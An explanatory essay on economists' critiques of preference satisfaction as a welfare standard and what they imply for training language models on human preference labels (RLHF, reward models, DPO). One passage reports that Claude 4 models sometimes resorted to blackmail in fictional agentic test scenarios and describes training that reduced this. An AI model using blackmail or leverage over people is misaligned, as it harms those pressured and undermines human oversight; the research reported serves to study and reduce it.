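# Critiques of Preference Satisfaction as a Measure of Welfare, and What They Imply for Training AI on Human Preferences

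## What does it mean to judge welfare, or train an AI, by preferences?

Welfare economists usually judge whether a change leaves a person better or worse off by preference satisfaction, meaning whether the person gets more of what they prefer. This standard requires no further theory of what makes a life go well. Economists and philosophers have argued over it for decades, and the argument has recently extended to AI because developers train language models partly on records of which of two answers a person preferred.

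A woman can rent either of two flats. She prefers the larger one, knowing that it is further from her work, and gets it. A year later, her commute takes two hours a day, the spare room is empty, and her life is going worse than it would have in the smaller flat, although nobody cheated her and she got what she chose.

Suppose that someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether two remedies are safe to take together. One answer is short and correct: both contain paracetamol, so taking full doses of both risks an overdose. The other gives four friendly paragraphs on rest and fluids but doesn't mention the shared ingredient. An annotator, a person who compares AI outputs so that developers can train on the judgements, picks the longer answer after a few minutes, without having a cold to treat. Lambert's lecture on training methods, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives a milder example.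 An imaginary annotator ranks "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" above "Paris", although a user filling in a form would need only the one word.

The woman bears the cost of her own choice. The annotator's choice lands on somebody else.

### Preference, utility and welfare

In economics, a person prefers one option to another when they rank it higher, all things considered. Because the ranking takes everything into account, a preference can differ from a craving. A smoker may crave a cigarette but still prefer to go without it, because they rank not smoking higher overall.

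Utility is a number attached to each option so that options higher in the ranking get higher numbers. Ordinal utility records only the order, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 carry the same information as 300, 2, 1. In cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the differences between the numbers also carry information. Neither kind of utility is a quantity of pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, a cardinal utility function represents them, and the person chooses as if maximising its expected value.

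Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A person's preference is satisfied when what they prefer actually happens, whether or not they notice or enjoy it. A father who wants his daughter's ship to reach port has his preference satisfied when it docks, even if the news never reaches him. So the definitions leave open whether satisfying a person's preferences makes them better off. Economists came to rely on preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare partly because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare pleasures.

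Cost-benefit analysis applies the claim. Suppose a town is considering a footbridge. An analyst estimates each resident's willingness to pay, which is the most they would give up to have the bridge, by asking them or by observing what people pay for similar things. Anna would pay up to £40 and Ben up to £10. Carl, whose view the bridge would spoil, would need £30 to accept it. The net benefit before building costs is £20, so the bridge passes if it costs £15 to build. Anna's £40 is a preference expressed in money. She would rather have the bridge and £40 less than keep the money and go without the bridge, but she would refuse to pay £41. The analyst counts this preference without asking whether the bridge will in fact do Anna any good.

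### From a label to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and at that stage it will reproduce harmful and useless text along with the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes it towards better outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps: annotators rank outputs; developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output; they train a reward model on the combined rankings; and they train the language model using the reward model's scores.

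In the cold remedies example, the language model produces two outputs for the same question, a long friendly one (A) and a short correct one (B). An annotator compares them and labels A as better than B. The form of the label depends on the interface. According to Lambert, annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so they had to favor one output, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. But he says almost everyone ends up training only on pairs, with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

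The reward model is a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Developers fit it so that its scores predict the labels, using a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the two scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%.

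The rule can also be used in reverse, to turn labels into scores. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about cold remedies and 73 choose A. The score gap that fits these labels is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. Fitting reaches this value through small adjustments. Each label for A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each label for B narrows it by an amount proportional to P. The adjustments cancel out when 73 × (1 − P) equals 27 × P, which happens when P is 0.73. Real pairs seldom get 100 labels each. The reward model instead learns from thousands of pairs which features tend to go with being chosen, so it can score outputs that no annotator has seen.

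The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same labels as scores of 105 and 104. The size of that difference reflects how lopsided the annotators' choices were, not how much was at stake. The difference is about 1 whether 73 out of 100 annotators like A a little better for its tone or 73 out of 100 choose A because they think B would put someone in hospital.

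The rule is closely related to a model of choice in economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces that model to revealed preference, the tradition of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Since people do not choose consistently, AI researchers usually assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when β is 0, and errors become rare as β grows. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities in place of scores. A 73% majority fits a utility gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of one half with β = 2 equally well, so the labels alone cannot show whether people prefer an option strongly or choose reliably.

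In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the reward model has learned to score long, friendly answers above short, correct ones, the language model shifts toward long, friendly answers, both on cold remedies and on other questions. Lambert points to a mismatch in this process, because developers train the reward model to predict labels but then rely on it to make the final language model good.

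Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without an explicit reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen output relative to that of the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores.

### Where preference labels now stand

RLHF is one part of how developers train current models, and its share has changed, but developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the company's models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and adds that chats on which users leave feedback, such as through thumbs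 buttons, may enter training. It does not specify how much of the preference data came from people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists vendors, experienced professionals, OpenAI's own models and users of its products as sources of data, but does not mention preference labels.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a change in training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios where they could act through software tools, and the researchers attributed this mainly to safety training that did not cover such settings. Anthropic now also trains on machine-written documents about the values it wants the models to have,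 on examples of good answers to hard ethical questions, and in a wider range of reinforcement learning environments.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge had confirmed that the assistant resisted the temptation, and misconduct on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. The result was worse when they selected transcripts by the score of the preference model they used for RLHF. They attribute this to the preference model of the time being poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. This is a company reporting on its own models, and on one kind of failure, but it suggests that a reward model may judge poorly in situations its labels don't cover.

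Developers do not need preferences when a program can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works mostly on mathematics and code. For example, the training system can compare the output with a known solution and reward a match. Even then, someone has to decide whether to reward style or brevity as well as correctness, and by how much.

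For open-ended tasks, an AI system can judge the outputs. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023, a model judges outputs against written principles. A newer variant has an AI judge score an output against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combines the scores into a reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a model that writes a rubric for each research question, rewarding it when the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The rubrics then supply the reward for a second model that writes reports. People's comparisons still influence the second model, though it never trains on them directly.

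Developers' written specifications of how their models should behave have also become more central to training. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec served as guidelines for the RLHF process. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presented the document as a target for both training and evaluation, and said that no single method teaches all the behaviour it describes. Anthropic similarly uses a constitution for Claude at several stages of training, and Claude draws on the text to produce training data. Neither company's training summary gives the proportions of these ingredients, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's conduct comes from human labels.

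### Choosing for oneself and labelling for others

When economists judge welfare by preferences, they look at the choices people make for their own lives. These people know things about themselves that an official does not, and they live with the results. An annotator compares texts that a stranger will usually use, then moves on to the next pair. Annotators also work under instructions. If they are asked "Which best fits company policy?", an example from Coyne, a conscientious annotator sets aside their own ranking.

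These differences affect how well an objection to the economists' standard applies to training AI on preferences. One objection is that people misjudge what will be good for them. This applies directly to the woman who took the larger flat. The annotator has no stake in the cold remedies, but may well misjudge what will be good for the person who asked. Economists often reply that a person is at least a better judge of her own interests than anyone else is. Even if that is true of the woman choosing a flat, it gives no support to a stranger's label.

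Economics and AI training also differ in what they do with preferences after measuring them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which tries to recover people's preferences and beliefs from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which typically takes the objective as given and works out how to act on it. RLHF does both. It first estimates a reward from labels, then treats that estimate as the goal. A wrong estimate of willingness to pay can lead a town to build a footbridge it should not have built, whereas errors in the reward affect the behavior of a model that may answer millions of people.

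Some feedback falls between the two cases. Users who press a thumbs-up button, or pick between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side, are judging for themselves and without instructions, much like the economist's subject. But they are still judging a text, usually before they have acted on it. For example, the person with the cold could press the button under the four friendly paragraphs before taking the tablets.

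## How did preference satisfaction become the economists' standard of welfare?

Early writers used "utility" to mean something a person feels. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, proposed in 1789 to judge laws by the pleasure and pain they cause. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* (Baujard, 2022) describes his calculus as starting from a list of elementary pains and pleasures, then weighting them by criteria such as intensity and duration. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. If pleasure is a quantity, one person's pleasure can be added to another's.

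Arthur Pigou, who founded welfare economics as a separate field in 1920, was more cautious and considered only the part of welfare that can be related to money. He defined a community's economic welfare as the satisfaction people get from the national income minus the dissatisfaction of producing it. Because satisfaction was the standard, people could be wrong about what would serve them. Pigou thought, for example, that they give too little weight to future pleasures.

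This approach gave economists an argument for redistribution. Suppose £100 moves from a rich household to a poor one. If the rich household loses 2 units of satisfaction and the poor one gains 10, total satisfaction rises by 8. The argument works only if each extra pound brings less satisfaction as income rises, and if the two households' satisfaction can be compared. According to Ackerman's *Utility and Welfare II* (1997), Pigou and his allies thought people's basic needs were similar enough to compare the average rich person with the average poor one. They favoured redistribution so long as it did not slow economic growth.

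### Demand theory needs only the order

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto pointed out that economists could explain what people buy without knowing how much satisfaction they get from it. He was working on general equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy can balance at once. According to Kawamata, Pareto's approach later became dominant because a ranking of options was enough to derive that theory's main results.

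Suppose a woman has £8 to spend on tea at £1 a cup and cake at £2 a slice. One utility function multiplies the number of cups by the number of slices, and another squares that product.

| Cups of tea | Slices of cake | Cups × slices | The same, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both functions predict that she will buy four cups and two slices, or four of each if cake falls to £1. Their predictions match at any prices because squaring these numbers never changes their order.

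But the two functions differ in how much each cup adds. If she has two slices of cake, each extra cup adds 2 units under the first function. Under the second, the first cup adds 4 units, the next 12 and the one after that 20. Under the square root of the first function, each cup adds less than the one before. All three functions fit her purchases equally well, so her purchases cannot show whether extra consumption brings her less and less satisfaction, as the case for redistribution required.

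John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen of the London School of Economics rebuilt demand theory on this basis in 1934. They replaced the satisfaction from another slice with the rate at which a person would swap one good for the other. In the example, this rate is the number of cups divided by the number of slices, whichever function one uses. At four cups and two slices, it is two cups per slice, which equals the price ratio, so she has no reason to change her basket.

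In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further and tried to do without utility. His theory of revealed preference starts from purchases and requires only that they be consistent. When the woman bought four cups and two slices, she could have had six cups and one slice for the same £8, so she revealed a preference for the first basket. If cake fell to £1 a slice, the first basket would cost £6 and the second £7. If she then bought the second, she would contradict her earlier choice.

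To draw conclusions about welfare from preferences, economists added the premise that a person is better off with one option than another if and only if she prefers it. Davis (1990), in *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*, gives this as an example of a plainly normative proposition, a claim about what is good for people. The premise was easy to overlook because economists kept the word "utility" after its meaning changed. It was natural to think that more utility made a person better off when the word meant satisfaction, but someone could reasonably deny this once it meant only a higher place in her ranking. Ackerman reports that the economist Joan Robinson similarly complained that economists who use Samuelson's theory still have to assume that people ought to get what they choose.

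### Robbins on comparing people

Pareto had shown that demand theory could manage without comparing people's satisfactions. Lionel Robbins, at the London School of Economics, argued that economic science had to avoid such comparisons. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* reconstructs the argument from Robbins's 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Robbins held that scientific claims must be testable by observation or introspection. If A says that he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B does, and B denies it, they can't settle the matter by observation, and neither can look into the other's mind. People make such comparisons every day, but their assumptions vary by time and place, which Robbins took as evidence that the comparisons rest on convention. On this view, nobody can rule out that a rich man gets more from an extra pound than a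 poor man does.

In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins traced his doubts to a story about an official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not think how to prove him wrong. He was willing to count people equally in politics, and he thought his dispute with other economists had only slight practical consequences.

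Many economists disagreed with Robbins. Edwin Cannan asked whether professors of economics really had to claim not to know what "better off" means. Ralph Souter replied that every science, even mathematics, rests on conventions. Terence Hutchison suggested that economists could define a comparison by how people visibly react to the same stimulus, and then test it. The comparison would be scientific once everyone accepted the definition, but the Brahmin could reject it. Robbins thought economists could still give advice, but that they should give it as a botanist gives opinions on garden layout, without claiming the authority of their science.

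### Compensation that nobody has to pay

If economists cannot compare different people's welfare, they can still approve a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one person better off, by that person's own ranking, and nobody worse off. Hardly any policy qualifies, because almost every policy makes someone worse off. An economy can also have no Pareto improvements left while some people starve, if feeding them would make anyone else worse off.

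In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle, proposed a test that more policies could pass. A change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The footbridge from the previous section passes. Anna and Ben would together give up £50 for it, so they could pay the builder £15 and Carl £30 for his lost view, and still have £5 left.

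Suppose they pay the builder and give Carl nothing. Carl is £30 worse off by his own reckoning, but the bridge still passes the test, which requires only that they could have compensated him. Kaldor regarded whether to pay compensation as a political question on which economists had no special authority. Ackerman gives the standard objection that if the winners are rich and the losers poor, compensation that nobody pays does not make the change desirable. If the winners do pay, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and the new test adds nothing.

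In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can contradict itself by approving a change and then approving its reversal. Suppose that under plan X Dora has two loaves and Emil has one cheese, and that under plan Y Dora has one loaf and Emil has two cheeses. Both would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of the same thing. Moving from X to Y harms Dora, but Emil could give her a cheese. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would still have one cheese, so the move passes. Moving back to X harms Emil, but Dora could give him a loaf. He would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would still have one loaf, so this move passes too.

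Economists amended the compensation test, but Samuelson showed in 1950 that it can rank policies only in special cases. That same year, Ian Little argued that anyone who recommends a policy because it passes the test has already made the value judgement that possible compensation is good enough. Most welfare theorists eventually gave up the test. As Davis notes, it survives in cost-benefit analysis, which still adds up what people would pay.

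### Did the ordinalists refute Pigou?

The economists who kept only the order of preferences are known as ordinalists, and textbooks have often presented their victory as scientific progress. In *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?*, Cooter and Rappoport (1984) argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists asked rather than finding better answers to the old ones. Pigou's generation wanted to know whether people had what they needed for a decent material life, while the ordinalists wanted to know what people would buy and which arrangements would satisfy more of their preferences.

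They seem to be right on this point. The tea and cake example shows that an economist can predict purchases without measuring satisfaction, but it is no evidence that a hungry family and a well-fed one gain equally from a loaf. Robbins's argument bears more directly on Pigou, but it shows only that comparisons of different people's gains fall short of a demanding standard of proof. Pigou only needed them to be roughly right on average across large groups.

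Cooter and Rappoport's explanation of the change is less secure. They hold that the ordinalists' economics was as normative as Pigou's because choosing what to study, and how, makes every theory a form of persuasion. Davis objects that this would make all theories normative in the same uninformative way. He puts more weight on A. J. Ayer's claim, made in the 1930s, that moral judgements express feelings and cannot be true or false. Economists who believed this had good reason to keep moral judgements out of their science. Philosophers had largely abandoned the doctrine by the early 1950s, but Davis thinks economists went on treating value judgements much as before. Ackerman adds the influence of behaviourism, the movement in psychology that confined itself to observable behaviour. This helps explain why most economists accepted in the 1930s what only a minority had accepted from Pareto.

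Even without Ayer, the ordinalists had reason to prefer their theory, because it assumes less. If two theories predict the same purchases and only one requires measuring pleasure, economists should prefer the other.

A second reason is that the standard doesn't require any official to decide what is good for people. Robbins began to doubt the older definition of economics, as the study of material welfare, partly because it left out concerts, which people pay for even though they have little to do with material needs. An economist who goes by preferences can let the people who pay for concerts and dinners rank them. Robbins (1932) saw a political danger in having officials do it, and wrote in a footnote, "Scratch a would-be planner and you usually find a would-be dictator." But an economist who defers to people's preferences must also accept the choice of the woman who took the larger flat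 and regretted it.

### How a cardinal score came back

Machine learning inherited its idea of preference partly from another branch of this history, the study of choice under risk. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this branch from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. The paper credits Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, with the first quantitative treatment.

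The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives cardinal utilities from a ranking of gambles, requires four things of a person's preferences:

- Completeness: she can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
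- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Suppose she ranks a seaside holiday above a city break, and a city break above staying at home. We can set the utility of the seaside at 1 and of home at 0. If a sure city break is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of the seaside and a 30% chance of home, its utility is 0.7. Squaring the utilities would now lower the city break to 0.49 and wrongly predict that she would give it up for a 60% chance of the seaside and a 40% chance of home. We can only move the zero and change the size of the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so the theorem does not solve Robbins's problem of comparing people.

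The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 instead gets its numbers from how often people choose one thing over another. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a more general rule from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If people choose tea three times as often as coffee, they should still do so when juice is also available. With only two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

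Reinforcement learning had separate roots in psychology and control engineering. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can write down the goal and measure success. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward from behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty Pareto would have recognised, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour.

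In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. They fitted a reward to the answers with the Bradley–Terry rule and trained the robot on that reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach one simulated robot to do backflips. Other researchers soon applied the method to language models. Lambert and colleagues observe that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related.

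RLHF follows economists in inferring preferences from choices and taking those preferences as given. Robbins held that economists cannot explain why people's valuations change, and a reward model likewise predicts labels without explaining why annotators gave them. But RLHF drops Samuelson's demand that choices be consistent. If annotators contradict themselves or each other, the Bradley–Terry model treats the contradictions as chance. Lambert and colleagues report that in published work reward models agreed with people on only about 60% to 75% of comparisons.

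The largest departure is that reward models use a cardinal score again. Squaring the tea drinker's utilities would not change any prediction, but if a reward model scores two outputs 3 and 2, squaring those scores raises the predicted share of annotators who choose the first from 73% to 99%.

Lambert argues that developers rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify a single score, although essentially none of its conditions hold. People's preferences shift while they are labelling, depend on how the options are framed, and can be circular. Annotators also never compare gambles, which would be a problem even if their preferences were perfectly consistent, because the training algorithm raises the average score and so treats scores as if they came from such comparisons. Suppose one version of a chatbot always gives answers that score 2, while another's answers score 5 half the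 time and 0 the other half. The second version averages 2.5, so training favours it. Whether a user should want it depends on how bad the worse answers are, and an answer can score 0 because it is dull or because it leaves out the risk of an overdose.

A single score fitted to many annotators' labels also puts different people's preferences on one scale, which Robbins thought could not be done scientifically. So RLHF lacks the ordinalists' first advantage, that their theory assumes less. It has the second only partly, because annotators do not simply report their own rankings. OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave annotators pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless.

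## Is a person better off whenever a preference is satisfied?

Economists deferred to people's own rankings partly so that no official would have to decide what is good for them. Whether this deference serves people well depends on what the rankings reflect. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2011) takes preferences to be "total subjective comparative evaluations" and concludes that satisfying them is not what makes people better off.

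A preference is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a person can want something without comparing it to anything else. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them, rightly or wrongly. *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen, 2013) explains that calling a preference an evaluation means it is more like a judgement than a feeling. It is total because the person takes everything into account, including moral principles and passing whims.

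In everyday speech, people contrast preference with duty. A man might say that he would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit his aunt. In Hausman's sense, if he goes, he prefers going, because his ranking of the options includes the promise. (Amartya Sen disagrees, and treats such commitments as separate from preferences.) Economists need Hausman's total sense because they predict what people will do from their preferences, beliefs and available options. If they left the promise out of the man's ranking, they would wrongly predict that he stays at home.

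Hausman considers two other meanings of "preference" and finds that neither supports the economists' standard. If the word meant a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, people would by definition prefer what they think is good for them. But willingness to pay doesn't measure preference in this sense, because Anna's £40 for the footbridge may include something for the neighbour who would be spared a long walk. If the word had its everyday meaning, a theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences would imply that the man is always worse off for keeping a promise he would rather break, although doing the right thing need not make people worse off, even if it sometimes does.

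Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) challenges Hausman's definition, arguing that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. The case against the welfare standard does not require such a definition either, only the weaker claim that the rankings economists work with reflect more than each person's own good.

### Getting what one prefers and gaining nothing

The simplest cases in which satisfying a preference doesn't make a person better off involve false beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to keep a preference standard, gives an example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B, which he wrongly believes is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him and B would do nothing. If the doctor satisfies Ron's preference, Ron stays ill.

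A choice based on a false belief can also misrepresent the person's preference. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* quotes Hausman's example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, so an economist who infers preferences from choices would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. Romeo's preference was sound, but he did not know what his options were, whereas Ron knows his options but is wrong about what one of them will do.

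Satisfying a preference can also leave a person worse off when she has made no mistake. A mother may spend the money for her hip operation on her son's treatment, knowing she will be in pain for years. She gets what she prefers, but her own life may still go worse. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) count preferences like hers, along with false beliefs, as the main reasons why welfare cannot be preference satisfaction.

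The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in 1984. In it, you talk to a seriously ill stranger on a train and come to want very much for him to recover. You never hear of him again, but years later he recovers. Your preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how your life has gone any better. Unlike the mother, you have lost nothing, and unlike Ron, you had no false beliefs, so better information would not have changed what you wanted.

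### Counting only informed preferences

Many defenders of the preference standard reply that it should count only some preferences. Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for medicine A, so on this view giving him A makes him better off, even though he asked for B. Richard Arneson's version also requires the person to deliberate thoroughly, calmly and without errors in reasoning.

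One difficulty is that a better-informed person may want things that are no use to the person as he is. James Griffin's example is a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Serving him caviar now would not seem to benefit him. Harsanyi answers that the man's informed preference is only for caviar eaten with a trained palate. Peter Railton builds the same point into his definition of a person's good by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would help.

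Harsanyi also argues that welfare should still be measured by preferences of some kind. Suppose Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and he chooses history. An observer might fairly say that he has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is more valuable, and Peter does not care about that sort of value, Harsanyi cannot see what argument could show that Peter chose wrongly. Using informed preferences recognizes that people can be mistaken about their own good, without letting anyone else's values override theirs.

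However, nobody can observe these preferences. Harsanyi suggests inferring them from the person's actual preferences and from what well-informed people want. This is easy for Ron, since nearly everyone with pneumonia wants the medicine that works. It is much harder for the woman choosing between flats, because well-informed people disagree about commuting and space. Harsanyi also admits that an observer can only use the best information she has, so two observers with different information will assign the same person different informed preferences. He also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste that someone affects because it is fashionable, and somebody has to decide which those are. This again requires the official whom the ordinalists wanted to do without, though she now has to argue from what the person would want. *A defence of informed preference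 satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection that nobody can reconstruct such preferences, but grants that practical and conceptual difficulties remain.

More information doesn't solve the problem of the stranger on the train. Parfit, Griffin and Thomas Scanlon therefore proposed counting only preferences about things that significantly affect the person's own life. Harsanyi doubts that this restriction is needed, because he thinks a sensible person gives remote concerns very little weight anyway. He may be right about the stranger, but someone who gives up a career to work on famine relief ranks other people's survival above her own comfort.

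Applying the restriction also raises a problem, because we have to know which things affect how well a person's life goes for her, and a theory of welfare was supposed to tell us that. In *The Evidential Solution?*, Pach (2020) reports Hausman and McPherson's conclusion that satisfying a person's preference, however well informed, does not make a state of affairs good for her. According to Decancq, Hausman compares this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates holds that the gods love piety because it is holy, and that their love does not make it holy. In the same way, a well-informed person looking after her own interests prefers something because it is good for her.

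Decancq finds Hausman's claim hard to assess because Hausman never defines what it is for something to be good for a person. Harsanyi would reject the claim, because he holds that friendship is good for human beings because they want it, and that it would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who did not enjoy company. Wanting does seem to matter for friendship, although one could also say that the solitary creatures miss nothing because they would not enjoy it. But the economists' standard covers medicines as well as friends, and Hausman seems clearly right about medicines. Ron should want medicine A because it will cure him, and it would cure him whatever he wanted.

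### Leaving out malice

Some preferences raise a moral problem even if satisfying them would benefit the person. Suppose Derek would pay £20 to see his enemy Carl lose his view to the footbridge. Without Derek, the bridge is worth £20 before building costs, so it fails a cost-benefit test if it costs £30 to build. Counting Derek's £20 raises the value to £40, so the bridge passes purely because he wishes Carl harm.

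Idealising Derek's preferences may not help, because he could be calm, consistent and fully informed and still hate Carl. In earlier work, Harsanyi excluded malice, envy, resentment and sadism on moral grounds. Utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Derek does not oblige anyone to help him hurt Carl. Harsanyi later proposed excluding all preferences about other people's lives from the calculation of social utility, even if they remain in each person's own utility. On this view, Derek may well gain from the bridge, but his gain should not count in its favour. Robert Goodin likewise defended "laundering" preferences before adding them up, rather than vetoing unacceptable results afterwards.

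Developers do something similar when they tell annotators to mark down an answer that would help a user harm someone else, even if the user would have preferred that answer. This is a moral judgement about which preferences to serve, and developers cannot derive it from preference data.

### Keeping people's actual desires

The philosopher Chris Heathwood instead defends the view that welfare depends on actual desires, including uninformed ones. In a 2005 article on "defective" desires, he argues that satisfying a desire can be good for someone in itself but bad for her overall because of its consequences. The woman who rented the larger flat did gain something when she got it. But over the next year the commute frustrated her desires to eat at a reasonable hour, see her friends and get enough sleep, and these frustrations together outweigh the gain. Heathwood can say that she is worse off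 without asking what a better-informed version of her would have wanted.

He also counts only what people want for its own sake. Ron wants medicine B only to get well, so on this theory he is no better off if he gets the drug but doesn't recover. To handle the case of the stranger on the train, Heathwood has proposed counting a desire only if the person is aware of getting what she wants. In later work he separates being disposed to choose something from being genuinely attracted to it. The man who visits his aunt out of duty chooses the visit without being attracted to it, so the theory need not imply that it benefits him.

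This is a stronger defence than the one economists usually give, but it requires them to accept more. The father whose daughter's ship has reached port gains nothing until he hears the news, which some people will find hard to accept. Satisfying Derek's malicious desires counts fully towards his own welfare. Heathwood accepts this because he thinks we confuse what is morally bad with what is bad for Derek. The theory also no longer concerns preferences in the economists' sense. A purchase reveals a total ranking, in which attraction and duty are already mixed, and it cannot show how many later desires the purchase will frustrate or how strong they will be. To use Heathwood's theory, an economist would need to add up the strengths of desires over a whole life, the kind of measurement the ordinalists gave up.

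### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson reject the theory that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. They hold that preferences can still indicate what is good for people, just as a working thermometer can indicate a fever without causing it. Economists can then go on using cost-benefit analysis without first settling what welfare is, provided that people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

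Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions, supported by Hausman's later book, that people must meet for their choices to be evidence of what is good for them. They must have true beliefs about which options are open to them, be competent to judge what would be good for them, and aim at their own good when they choose. A slightly hungry woman who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger meets the first two conditions but not the third, so her choice is not evidence that going without lunch is good for her.

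Pach finds two reasons in Hausman and McPherson for trusting people's preferences over an official's judgement. The first is that people know and care more about their own lives than an official does, and the second is that their mistakes are likely to be less systematic than the government's. If some people overvalue a bridge and others undervalue it, their errors partly cancel in the total. Pach adds climate policy as a case where the conditions for trusting preferences fail, because few people understand the consequences well and many of those who care about them are not thinking of their own interests.

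In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) sees little reason to satisfy preferences when they are poor evidence of welfare. Hersch mentions another possible reason, that a democratic government should do what its people want, but this is a reason to respect their will and does not show that they will benefit.

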